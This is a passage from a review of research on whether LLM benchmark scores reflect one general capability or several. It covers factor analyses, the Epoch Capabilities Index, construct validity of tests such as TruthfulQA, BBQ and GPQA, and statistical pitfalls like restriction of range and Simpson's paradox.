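*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. Claude 2.0 has an estimated capability of 1.40 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 80% and 93%. This approach can produce comparable capability estimates for models that were tested on different benchmarks.

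Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variance. That figure somewhat overstates the formula's predictive power, because the capabilities, difficulties and slopes were estimated from the same scores. A better check is how well the index predicts a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that the model can complete at a given success rate. The index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, while GPQA Diamond alone explained 75% and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Pooling many tests therefore seems to capture something that helps predict performance beyond those tests.

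The index assumes a single dimension, so its existence is not evidence that capability has only one. Ho and colleagues state that one number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities and that they used one for simplicity. A later extension, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, replaces the single number with four skill axes. One reason is that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single ranking by difficulty fits both.

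Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. It included only models with at least eight scores and benchmarks created in 2023 or later, which excludes TruthfulQA and BLiMP. The first component captured about half of the variance, and all its weights were positive. GPQA Diamond had the largest weight (0.30), followed by the programming test Aider polyglot (0.29). Most other listed tests had weights between 0.22 and 0.28, so the component is close to a plain average.

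Half is well below the 75% to 80% in the Artificial Analysis data, most likely because Epoch AI's collection is more varied and includes tests of video understanding, computer use and playing games. It is still a large share. With 18 unrelated tests, the number Epoch AI lists by name, the first component would explain only about 6% of the variation. However, Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the most similar models, which probably strengthened any pattern already in the known scores.

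### TruthfulQA shares a factor with older tests

Only older collections of general-ability tests include TruthfulQA. Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *metabench*, used results from more than 5,000 models on six benchmarks: TruthfulQA, WinoGrande, MMLU, HellaSwag, the science test ARC and the school mathematics test GSM8K. They could reconstruct each benchmark's score from fewer than 3% of the 28,632 questions, with an average error of 1.24 percentage points. A single factor underlay their estimates of ability on the six benchmarks and had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the total score.

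The 0.94 correlation is limited evidence about TruthfulQA, which could be an exception without lowering it much. If five benchmarks agreed perfectly and a sixth were unrelated to them, the factor behind the five would still correlate at 0.98 with the total of all six. The accurate reconstruction doesn't rule out an exception either, because the shortened test includes TruthfulQA questions. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, by contrast, found a factor largely specific to TruthfulQA.

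### Some studies find a few broad factors

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied the scores of 77 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, on eight benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. The first principal component, which they named general capability, was a weighted average of all the benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variance. The second, reasoning capability, emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third, programming capability, emphasised mainly programming. The three components together explained about 97% of the variance.

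The smaller components helped with prediction. Ruan and colleagues used results from weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, on tasks that take many steps, and found that programming capability mattered most. But the components may describe TruthfulQA poorly even though they explain 97% of the variance across the eight benchmarks. If all eight counted equally, the remaining 3% would equal about a quarter of one benchmark's variance, and all of it could come from TruthfulQA.

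*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of test results. It found a sharper division, into three factors: comprehension, language modeling (predicting the next words of ordinary text) and reasoning. Together the factors explained 82% of the variance. TruthfulQA and the social-bias test BBQ loaded on reasoning at 1.03 and 1.01, alongside the mathematics tests. (Loadings can exceed 1 when the factors are correlated.) BLiMP loaded on language modeling at 0.80.

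The raw correlations show the same split. TruthfulQA correlated at 0.92 with GSM8K, a mathematics test, and at −0.05 with BLiMP. In this set of models, TruthfulQA seemed to measure much the same thing as GSM8K, and BLiMP was almost unrelated to either. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a general factor can fail to explain scores on one of the three benchmarks.

A few models strongly influenced that result. Two early OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored more than three standard deviations above the mean on the reasoning factor. Their squared scores make up about 78% of the total for all 29 models, so TruthfulQA's loading largely reflects these two models' strong performance on both truthfulness and mathematics. A much smaller OpenAI model, text-ada-001, accounts for more than half of the variation on the language-modeling factor. Burnell and colleagues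 acknowledged that the sample was small and the fit poor. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples and found nearly the same three groups, but this does not make up for the lack of other strong models in the data.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* looked for groups of benchmarks by removing the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative, which the paper interprets as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. However, the first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it makes each model's remaining scores add up to nearly zero. The average correlation must then be close to −1/4, whether or not the models specialise. The positive correlations are more informative. GPQA still correlated with competition mathematics (0.59),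 and GSM8K with a coding test (0.53), which may reflect a difference between hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work.

These results are compatible with a dominant general factor if the broad factors correlate with one another. In Burnell and colleagues' data, comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modeling. Reasoning and language modeling correlated at only 0.22, and with 29 models the true correlation could be zero. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement over the number of factors partly to changes in which AI systems were available to test.

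### "General reasoning" is a doubtful name for the factor

The general factor could be interpreted as reasoning, because mathematics, science and coding tests load so strongly on it. In Ilić and Gignac's study, the test with the highest loading (0.96) combined statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics. In the 156-model study, science and programming tests have the highest loadings, while MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, which require a lot of factual knowledge, have some of the lowest.

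But the differences in loadings are small, and some do not fit the name. Competition mathematics is perhaps the purest reasoning test of the ten, yet its loading (0.870) is almost the same as that of IFBench (0.861), which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Humanity's Last Exam may have the lowest loading because many models got almost everything wrong, which would leave little variation to explain. Knowledge and reading tests also load on Ilić and Gignac's general factor, in addition to a smaller second factor.

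The studies with several factors provide a more direct check, since they separate reasoning from general ability. Ruan and colleagues' reasoning component is uncorrelated with their general one by construction. Burnell and colleagues did not fit a general factor above their three, but one can be estimated from the correlations among them. If a general factor alone accounted for those correlations, it would have a correlation of √(0.43 × 0.51 / 0.22), or about 1.0, with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modeling. On those figures, which are rough with so few models, "general comprehension" would be a better name for the factor than "general reasoning".

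Benchmarks are also hard to sort by the ability they test. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) classified 24 benchmarks as centred on either knowledge or reasoning, but noted that many require both. GPQA is one example, as a model must know some quantum mechanics before it can reason about an electron's spin. A factor on which nearly every test loads cannot show whether knowledge or reasoning matters. Epoch AI's term, "general capability", is safer because it does not name a mechanism.

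### One ability, or many that improve together

Epoch AI describes two explanations for why a single dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes their model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve. Developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

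Benchmark scores look almost the same whether models have one general ability or many separate abilities that are correlated. Suppose models have ten separate abilities, each with its own perfectly accurate test. Developers with more money, data and staff tend to do better on all ten, so the models' levels on any two abilities correlate at 0.75. Factor analysis would find one factor with loadings of 0.87 (the square root of 0.75) that explains 75% of the variance. Now suppose there is only one ability, and ten imperfect tests each measure it with a loading of 0.87. Any two tests would again correlate at 0.75. Factor analysis works from the correlations, which are identical in the two cases, so it cannot distinguish them. The 75% of variance explained by one factor across the 156 models could have arisen either way.

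Benchmark scores could rise together without any shared ability, and this explanation is more plausible for models than for people because of how developers build models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks. Both practices can raise many scores at once.

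Exceptions to the general pattern are therefore more informative than the pattern. In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component had positive weights for tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out office tasks, and negative weights for two tests of visual understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found similar exceptions to their one-number formula. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

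Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. If there were only one ability to improve, a developer's priorities should not produce such a pattern. But the component was only borderline significant, and the Claude models that score highest on it date from 2024 and 2025. Some of the effect could also come from the test conditions. Ho and colleagues note that results from outside Epoch AI generally do not use the same supporting software for every model, and some of that software may suit one developer's models better than another's.

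Another exception in Burnell and colleagues' data bears directly on BLiMP. Instruction-tuned models scored higher on the reasoning factor (correlation 0.44) and lower on the language-modeling factor (correlation −0.50), which does not fit a single general ability. The lower language-modeling scores may not mean that the models lost grammatical knowledge, though. The language-modeling tests depend on the probabilities a model gives to ordinary text, and instruction tuning deliberately moves a model away from predicting such text.

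Epoch AI suggests that one could tell the two worlds apart by finding a benchmark of something unusual, making sure its questions did not appear in the training data, and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. They should correlate in the deep world, because the same ability would govern the new task, but we would have no particular reason to expect this in the contingent world, because no developer would have worked on that task. The test is difficult because outsiders cannot see what a model learned from, so they cannot easily know what is unusual for it. Epoch AI also suspects a selection effect, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention.

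*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* came fairly close to this test. It adapted three psychological tests for ten models: completing visual patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks, as the deep view would predict. But the image version of the pattern test correlated with that average at only 0.09, though with ten models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Models also struggled with images throughout the study, so the image version may have measured their ability to see the puzzle more than to solve it.

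A more direct test would be to train copies of one model on different narrow skills, with the same amount of computation for each, and then test every copy on all the skills. If one ability underlies the skills, each copy should improve broadly, but if the abilities are separate, each should improve mainly on the skill it was trained on. Epoch AI notes that developers invest heavily in specialised training data for particular industries. This is only weak evidence that improvements don't spread easily, because developers might invest in such data even if improvements spread well.

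The reason these scores correlate matters more for future models than for those already tested. If the correlation comes from a shared underlying ability, TruthfulQA and GPQA scores should continue to rise and fall with general capability. If it depends on developers working on both science and truthfulness, a developer could keep working on science while neglecting truthfulness, and a correlation that had held for years could weaken within one generation of models.

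## The case that benchmark names do not show what is measured

Some researchers think we should check what a benchmark measures before using its scores to count abilities. Those who count abilities usually assume that each test measures what its name suggests. They treat TruthfulQA as a test of truthfulness and GPQA as a test of expert knowledge, then ask whether those abilities are separate from reasoning. If TruthfulQA measured something other than truthfulness, its correlation with a mathematics test would not show whether truthfulness and reasoning are separate.

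In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and found recurring problems that weaken claims about what the tests measure.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, required that different tests of one concept agree (convergent validity) and that tests of different concepts agree less (discriminant validity). *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) applies such ideas to AI and asks whether Mathematical Olympiad problems capture all the components of reasoning and only those.

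If models that do well on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, also do well on FrontierMath, that is convergent evidence that both measure mathematical ability. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that if MATH correlates just as strongly with a geography quiz, we have no grounds for saying that MATH and FrontierMath measure mathematical ability in particular. They might only measure how well a model does on benchmarks in general.

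Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failed test is a social intelligence test that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts, on memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. They also correlated at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of a mental alertness test, even though those parts used different kinds of task. The scores therefore gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

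Scores also depend on the method of testing. In an early study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have reflected a general opinion of each child more than any particular trait.

To separate the effects of concept and method, Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring several concepts with each of several methods. For example, researchers could test reasoning and social bias, each with both multiple-choice questions and written answers. The two reasoning tests should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a bias test, even one in the same format. Campbell and Fiske thought most tests of individual differences would fail the same-format comparison.

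### A study of 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted these ideas to language models. They ran 53 instruction-tuned models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. These models are more varied and more recent than those Maimon and colleagues used. The open ones range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the closed ones include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

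Benchmark papers describe what they measure in many different ways, so Desai and colleagues gave each benchmark one of eleven broad labels. They used the categories of the HELM collection where these existed and grouped the other benchmarks by the descriptions in their original papers. For example, they gave the label "safety detection" to both a test described as measuring "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety" dataset.

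Of the three benchmarks, only TruthfulQA is among the 56. Following HELM, Desai and colleagues labelled it "knowledge", together with MMLU, the medical exam test MedQA and two other question-answering tests. The study has no label for truthfulness, so it cannot show whether truthfulness is separate from knowledge. It also used a version of TruthfulQA in which models choose a letter, rather than the version in which they write an answer or the one that compares the probabilities of whole answers.

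They first removed eight benchmarks whose rankings looked unreliable. On four of these, including IMDB and BoolQ, the best model scored little higher than the median one. The other four mostly measured whether models put their answers in the right format. One was bAbI, which told models to answer in one word although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two. On those 52 questions, 47 models scored zero. If the version that Maimon and colleagues used had similar problems, the factor that bAbI shares with TruthfulQA would partly reflect how well models follow formatting instructions.

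### Shared labels predict little agreement

Desai and colleagues computed the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks and compared pairs that share a label with pairs that do not. Safety tests often failed the convergence check. Correlations among tests of refusal, safety detection and bias varied widely, and many were close to zero or negative. The average correlation between tests with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability tests than for safety tests.

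The capability tests correlated with one another but failed the discrimination check. Excluding summarisation, which was distinct, two capability tests with the same label, such as "reasoning", correlated no more strongly on average than two with different labels (the difference was 0.00 to two decimal places).

Two tests can rank models similarly even if the models succeed on them for different reasons, so Desai and colleagues also examined answers to individual questions. This was possible for 37 benchmarks. They used a standard model from educational testing:

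P(correct) = σ(θ − *b*)

Here θ is the model's level on an unobserved trait, *b* is the question's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula twice, once with a single θ per model for both tests and once with a separate θ for each test. They hid a fifth of the answers and checked which version predicted them better.

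The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. A gain of 0.012 from separate traits means this probability rises by 1.2 percentage points.

| Pair of benchmarks | Mean gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| Two over-refusal tests | 0.010 |
| A reasoning test and a knowledge test | 0.011 |
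| Two capability tests with the same label | 0.012 |
| An ethics test and a capability test | 0.012 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| Two refusal tests | 0.021 |
| Two safety tests with the same label | 0.032 |
| A refusal test and an over-refusal test | 0.062 |

By this measure, two reasoning tests have slightly less in common than a reasoning test and a knowledge test. The gains are all small, probably because the predictions in both versions depend largely on how difficult each question is. But their order is hard to reconcile with the idea that the reasoning tests measure the same distinct ability.

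The first row also contains the study's best evidence on TruthfulQA, whose correlations with individual tests appear only in a large heat map. This analysis used four knowledge tests, which form six pairs, three of them including TruthfulQA. Even if the other three pairs showed no gain, the average gain for TruthfulQA's pairs would be only about 0.004. One trait therefore predicts answers to TruthfulQA and to exam questions almost as well as two traits do. However, all four tests use lettered options, so part of the shared trait could be skill at multiple-choice questions.

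Some safety tests also resembled capability tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly, in absolute value, with capability tests than with tests of other safety concepts (by 0.04 on average). Some of these correlations were negative. WMDP, for instance, is labelled "unsafe behaviour" but tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, so models that answer more questions correctly look less safe. The score also depends on how often a model refuses to answer. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions.

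Refusal and over-refusal appeared to be the clearest case of separate concepts, but a single tendency to refuse could explain both scores. Refusal tests reward a model for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal tests penalise it for declining harmless ones. A stronger tendency to refuse would therefore raise the first score and lower the second, which fits the correlation of −0.42 between them. The formula with one θ cannot represent two scores that move in opposite directions. Desai and colleagues describe reversing the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores to deal with this, but not the over-refusal scores. The gain of 0.062 may therefore come from the opposite directions of the two scores rather than from a second concept.

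### The effect of answer format

The benchmarks do not cover every combination of concept and method, but several bias tests come close, giving separate scores for gender and race. If these scores measured gender bias and racial bias, gender scores from different tests should agree. But correlations between scores for different groups on the same test averaged 0.72 higher than correlations between scores for the same group on different tests. A model's gender score on one test is therefore a poor guide to its gender score on another.

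Desai and colleagues then ran a regression on the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, predicting the correlation between two tests from whether they shared a label and whether they shared an answer format. With three formats (multiple choice, short answers matched to a key, and free answers judged by a language model), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When formats were grouped only by whether a language model judged the answers, the coefficient rose to 0.526 for format and fell to −0.058 for label. The result did not change when they replaced the judge on the four benchmarks where this was possible.

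These figures probably overstate the effect of format. In this comparison, a language model judges all but one of the refusal tests and none of the other tests, so the two-category version of format is almost the same as the split between refusal tests and everything else. The main evidence that can separate the effect of format from that of refusal is the one exception, a multiple-choice refusal test from the SG-Bench collection. Its rankings grouped with those of other multiple-choice tests and not with those of the other refusal tests, which supports the format explanation, but it is only one test.

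Maimon and colleagues' factors also tended to separate tasks with written answers from multiple-choice tasks. If researchers compare written TruthfulQA answers with multiple-choice science questions, the difference in format alone could make truthfulness look more distinct than it is.

### BBQ accuracy follows reasoning tests

Desai and colleagues also developed a test for benchmarks that may have the wrong label. For BBQ accuracy, the relabelling statistic is:

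mean |ρ| with reasoning tests − mean |ρ| with the other bias tests

The result was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), where a positive value means that BBQ accuracy is more closely related to reasoning tests than to bias tests. Burnell and colleagues had found the same pattern in older models, so this is a successful test of an existing hypothesis on mostly new data.

A possible explanation is that accuracy on these questions does not distinguish stereotyping from poor reasoning. For example, one ambiguous question states that a man and a woman often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. A model might choose the man because it has a stereotype about men or because it reasons badly.

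The result matters in practice because developers use BBQ accuracy to report on bias. Desai and colleagues looked at eleven recent model releases and found that three reported BBQ accuracy. It was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. An improvement in these figures could come entirely from better reasoning.

The evidence suggests that BBQ accuracy depends more on general ability than on anything BBQ shares with other bias tests, but it does not establish that BBQ measures reasoning. The statistic compares BBQ with other bias tests whose results barely agree with one another, so almost any bias test that follows general ability would look mislabelled. The study also found no difference between reasoning and most other capability labels, so BBQ might have matched knowledge or comprehension tests equally well.

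A second bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, asks models to guess whether a person earns more than $50,000 and measures how far the guesses differ between groups. Its statistic was 0.14 in favour of knowledge. A model that knows more about real inequality may show larger gaps and so get a worse score. This result is weaker than the BBQ result because Desai and colleagues chose the hypothesis after seeing a strong correlation in the same data. The statistic did not favour a new label for OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, where it was between −0.62 and −0.52 for the three capability labels they tried.

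Nine main results were repeated on 27 models from before October 2024 and 26 later ones to check whether older models were responsible for the findings. Eight results held in both groups. The ninth, for OR-Bench, was in the same direction but no longer statistically clear in the smaller samples.

### Weak agreement may reflect a broad concept

Two bias tests can disagree even when both are good. One might measure stereotypes about people in a story while the other measures unequal treatment of job applicants, and a model could do well on only one. Desai and colleagues accept this and do not treat low correlations as evidence of badly made tests. They note that many safety concepts may have several parts, and compare this to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. The score adds up five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, that need not correlate.

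This argument defends the tests, but not using one test to represent a whole concept. A doctor who measured only heart rate would not report it as the Apgar score. If bias has several weakly related parts, a developer who reports only BBQ results leaves most of them out. Desai and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors state exactly which concept they mean and what its limits are, because otherwise nobody can tell a failed measurement from a disagreement about definitions.

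Capability tests may also have failed to separate into groups because the labels are too broad. "Reasoning" here covers school mathematics, law-exam puzzles, filling in missing entries in a table and choosing a sensible continuation of a text. Narrower groups may separate better. Epoch AI's correlations were modestly higher within categories such as mathematics or coding than between them, which suggests that specific labels can be somewhat informative.

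General ability could also raise correlations among all capability tests and hide smaller differences between concepts. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove its effect and suggest using the first principal component to do so. If labels predicted the remaining correlations, that would be some evidence that the tests measure distinct concepts.

### Validity may require a stated theory

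Even perfect data would not show how much two tests ought to agree. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers need to decide this before they build a benchmark. A nomological network is a theory of how a concept relates to other concepts and to observable tasks. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea to psychology in 1955. On their view, a concept such as "reasoning" gets its meaning largely from its place in such a network.

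Freiesleben prefers this account to two rivals. Denny Borsboom's causal account requires that an ability exists and that differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this requirement is too strict for language models, because research on their internal workings has mostly explained narrow behaviours, such as addition. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead ask whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of a score. Freiesleben objects that this offers little help in deciding what "reasoning" means.

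He proposes building a benchmark in four steps, with reasoning as the example:

1. State which tasks make up reasoning, such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and how it should relate to other abilities. A theory might predict a positive correlation with working memory and none with emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each task. Check that its questions represent the task and did not appear in the models' training data, and that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task.
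3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score and compare its correlations with the predictions.
4. If they conflict, revise either the benchmarks or the theory.

The fourth step is the hardest because a failed prediction does not show whether the theory or the benchmark is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since methods for validating AI benchmarks are still immature. That could be a mistake when the theory predicts no correlation between two abilities. Scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together across language models, so a good emotional intelligence test might well correlate with a good reasoning test. Rejecting the tests for that reason would mean expecting language models to follow a human pattern they may not share.

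Freiesleben's example uses a theory of human abilities, which he recognises may not fit language models. He starts there because people will understand "reasoning" in its ordinary human sense whatever researchers intend. Researchers can revise the theory as evidence comes in. Borsboom objects that correlations, however large, cannot establish what a test measures. Freiesleben replies that if an ability causes the scores, the predicted correlations should appear, so checking them is at least a necessary test. Even if no ability causes the scores, he thinks a good match with the predictions partly justifies using the human term.

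For TruthfulQA, the theory would have to specify how closely truthfulness should follow knowledge. The two must be connected to some degree, because reliably rejecting a misconception requires knowledge that it is false. Until someone states how strong the connection should be, TruthfulQA's high correlation with general capability cannot by itself show whether the test is valid.

### Disabling parts of a model

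*Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) disabled the parameters that seemed most important for a particular ability and measured how much a model's benchmark scores fell. This method is more direct than correlating scores across models, which cannot show what happens inside any one model.

They defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, long-term knowledge and spatial reasoning, and used a language model to write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten people with relevant training then matched a sample of questions to the abilities and chose the intended one 92.2% of the time. For each ability, Kim and colleagues estimated how much every parameter affected performance on the questions. They then set the top 1.024% of parameters to zero, leaving alone the attention layers, which combine information from different words. Their impact score is:

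(original score − score after disabling) / (original score − chance score)

A score of 0 means that disabling the parameters made no difference, and a score of 1 means that it reduced the model to guessing.

The main results come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Many of them do not match the benchmarks' names. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, disabling long-term knowledge had more effect (0.091) than disabling quantitative reasoning (0.060). LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended more on temporal and commonsense reasoning (both 0.033) than on deduction (0.019). CommonsenseQA depended most on inductive reasoning (0.064), and disabling commonsense reasoning tied for the smallest effect (0.026).

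These results may partly reflect general damage to the model, since disabling almost any ability lowered almost every score a little. On NQ-Open, which asks factual questions, disabling spatial reasoning had the largest effect (0.094), slightly above long-term knowledge (0.086). There is no obvious reason for factual questions to depend most on spatial reasoning. Disabling an equal number of random parameters would show how much of each drop is unrelated to the chosen ability, but neither of the paper's two validation checks does this.

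The published numbers are also inconsistent. Without contextual recall, the model's NQ-Open score fell from 0.179 to 0.120. The formula gives an impact of 0.33 for this drop, but the paper lists 0.088. For GSM8K, it gives 0.049, but the paper lists 0.072. The exact ranking of abilities is therefore uncertain.

Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other models of similar size. The profiles had similarity scores between 0.53 and 0.89, where 1 means identical. Kim and colleagues took scores above 0.5 as a sign of broad consistency, but two profiles of random numbers would usually score above 0.5 too, so this is weak evidence that the results apply to other models.

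The study's ten benchmarks do not include TruthfulQA, BLiMP or GPQA. Its method could show whether GPQA depends more on stored knowledge or on deduction. Truthfulness and grammar are not among the study's ten abilities, so before applying the method to TruthfulQA and BLiMP, researchers would need new sets of questions about both and would then have to establish that the questions measure those abilities.

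## How the models compared and the noise in scores change the result

The three studies below used factor analysis to examine benchmark overlap, and found one, three and eight factors behind the scores. They analyzed different models and tests, and used different rules for how many factors to keep.

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for the number of factors | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
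| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of the variance | 8 |

(The Hull method looks for the point where another factor no longer improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity.)

The number of factors an analysis finds can change, even when the abilities behind the scores do not, depending on how varied the models are, how noisy the scores are, whether the analysis uses whole benchmarks or single questions, and which rule it uses to count factors.

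### Effective dimensionality

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measured overlap without deciding factor by factor what to keep. Their measure, effective dimensionality, uses the eigenvalues λ, which are the amounts of variance along each principal component:

ED = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If two rescaled benchmarks have a correlation of *r*, their correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 1 + *r* and 1 − *r*. When the correlation is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and the effective dimensionality is 2² / (1.9² + 0.1²) = 4/3.62, or about 1.1. When the correlation is zero, both eigenvalues are 1 and the effective dimensionality is 4/2 = 2. A correlation of −0.9 also gives about 1.1, because the measure does not depend on whether the two scores rise together or move in opposite directions.

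Sha and Zhao applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on Hugging Face that stopped taking new entries in March 2025. It reports six scores per model: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval (following precise instructions), BBH (difficult reasoning puzzles), MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). Across 4,576 models, the six scores had an effective dimensionality of only 1.7. The value stayed between 1.5 and 2.2 in seven subgroups, such as models from one family or of similar size.

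The clearest overlap is between BBH and MMLU-Pro, which have a rank correlation of 0.96, and at least 0.88 in every subgroup. They rank models in nearly the same order even though BBH contains puzzles and MMLU-Pro contains exam questions.

One of the six benchmarks could be distinct from the rest even with an effective dimensionality of 1.7. Six rescaled benchmarks would produce that value if every pair correlated at 0.72, or if five correlated with one another at 0.89 and the sixth was uncorrelated with them. On this leaderboard all 15 correlations are positive, so no benchmark is that isolated, but some pairs correlate much less than others (0.32 for IFEval and MuSR). A single summary number cannot show whether a particular test, such as TruthfulQA or BLiMP, is distinct from the others in its set.

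### A narrow range of models weakens correlations

Correlations tend to be weaker among models of similar ability, and a formula shows by how much. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at *r* among all models, and a study includes only models whose scores on one benchmark spread *u* times as widely. If the relationship between the benchmarks is linear and otherwise unchanged, the new correlation is

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

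Halving the original spread lowers a correlation of 0.8 to 0.4/√0.52, or about 0.55. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. The weaker correlations leave more variance outside the main factor, so the same benchmarks can seem to measure more distinct capabilities.

This may be part of the reason Maimon and colleagues found eight factors and Burnell and colleagues found three. The open models in Maimon's study have between 2 and 27 billion parameters, whereas the models in Burnell's range from 0.4 to 530 billion. But range cannot be the whole explanation, because Burnell and colleagues still found three factors rather than one.

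Differences in release date also inflate correlations, as Epoch AI warned. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fitted a linear trend of score against release date for 19 models on five benchmarks. Release date alone explained between 47% of the variance in scores (on the school mathematics test GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond). Once this trend was removed, the first principal component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but parallel analysis still supported one factor. Differences in release date therefore explain only part of the general factor in these data.

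The same paper suggests that the general factor weakened when models specialised for reasoning arrived. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% for four models released from September 2024 onwards. With only four models, though, the first component would typically explain roughly 60% of the variance even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the relationships between abilities changed, and the paper notes that its sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

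### MATH and MuSR change from a positive to a negative correlation

Sha and Zhao found that the choice of models had a larger effect. Across all 4,576 models, MATH and MuSR have a rank correlation of about +0.50. In a subset of 188 models, which over-represents well-known ones, the correlation is −0.64 (95% confidence interval −0.71 to −0.54). Someone who saw only the subset might conclude that there is a trade-off between mathematics and reasoning about stories. GPQA's correlation with MATH also changes sign, from positive on the full leaderboard to −0.34 in the subset.

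Sha and Zhao describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship reverses when the data are split into groups, and name model size as the hidden variable. Large models could outscore small ones on both tests even if, among models of the same size, those better at one test were worse at the other. But their checks suggest that size explains only part of the reversal. Within the subset, controlling for the number of parameters leaves the correlation almost unchanged, at −0.63. On the full leaderboard, the same adjustment lowers the correlation to +0.32. The correlation is also positive in all seven subgroups of the leaderboard, including groups of similar-sized models.

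MATH and MuSR have a correlation of +0.50 on the full leaderboard but −0.64 among the 188 models. A narrow range of total scores can cause such a reversal, because when models have similar totals on two benchmarks, those that score higher on one tend to score lower on the other. To explain this reversal, the totals on MATH and MuSR would have to spread only about 27% as widely in the subset as on the full leaderboard. If the totals on BBH and MMLU-Pro narrowed by as much, their correlation would fall from 0.96 to about 0.56, but it is still 0.96 among the 188 models. A narrow range is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

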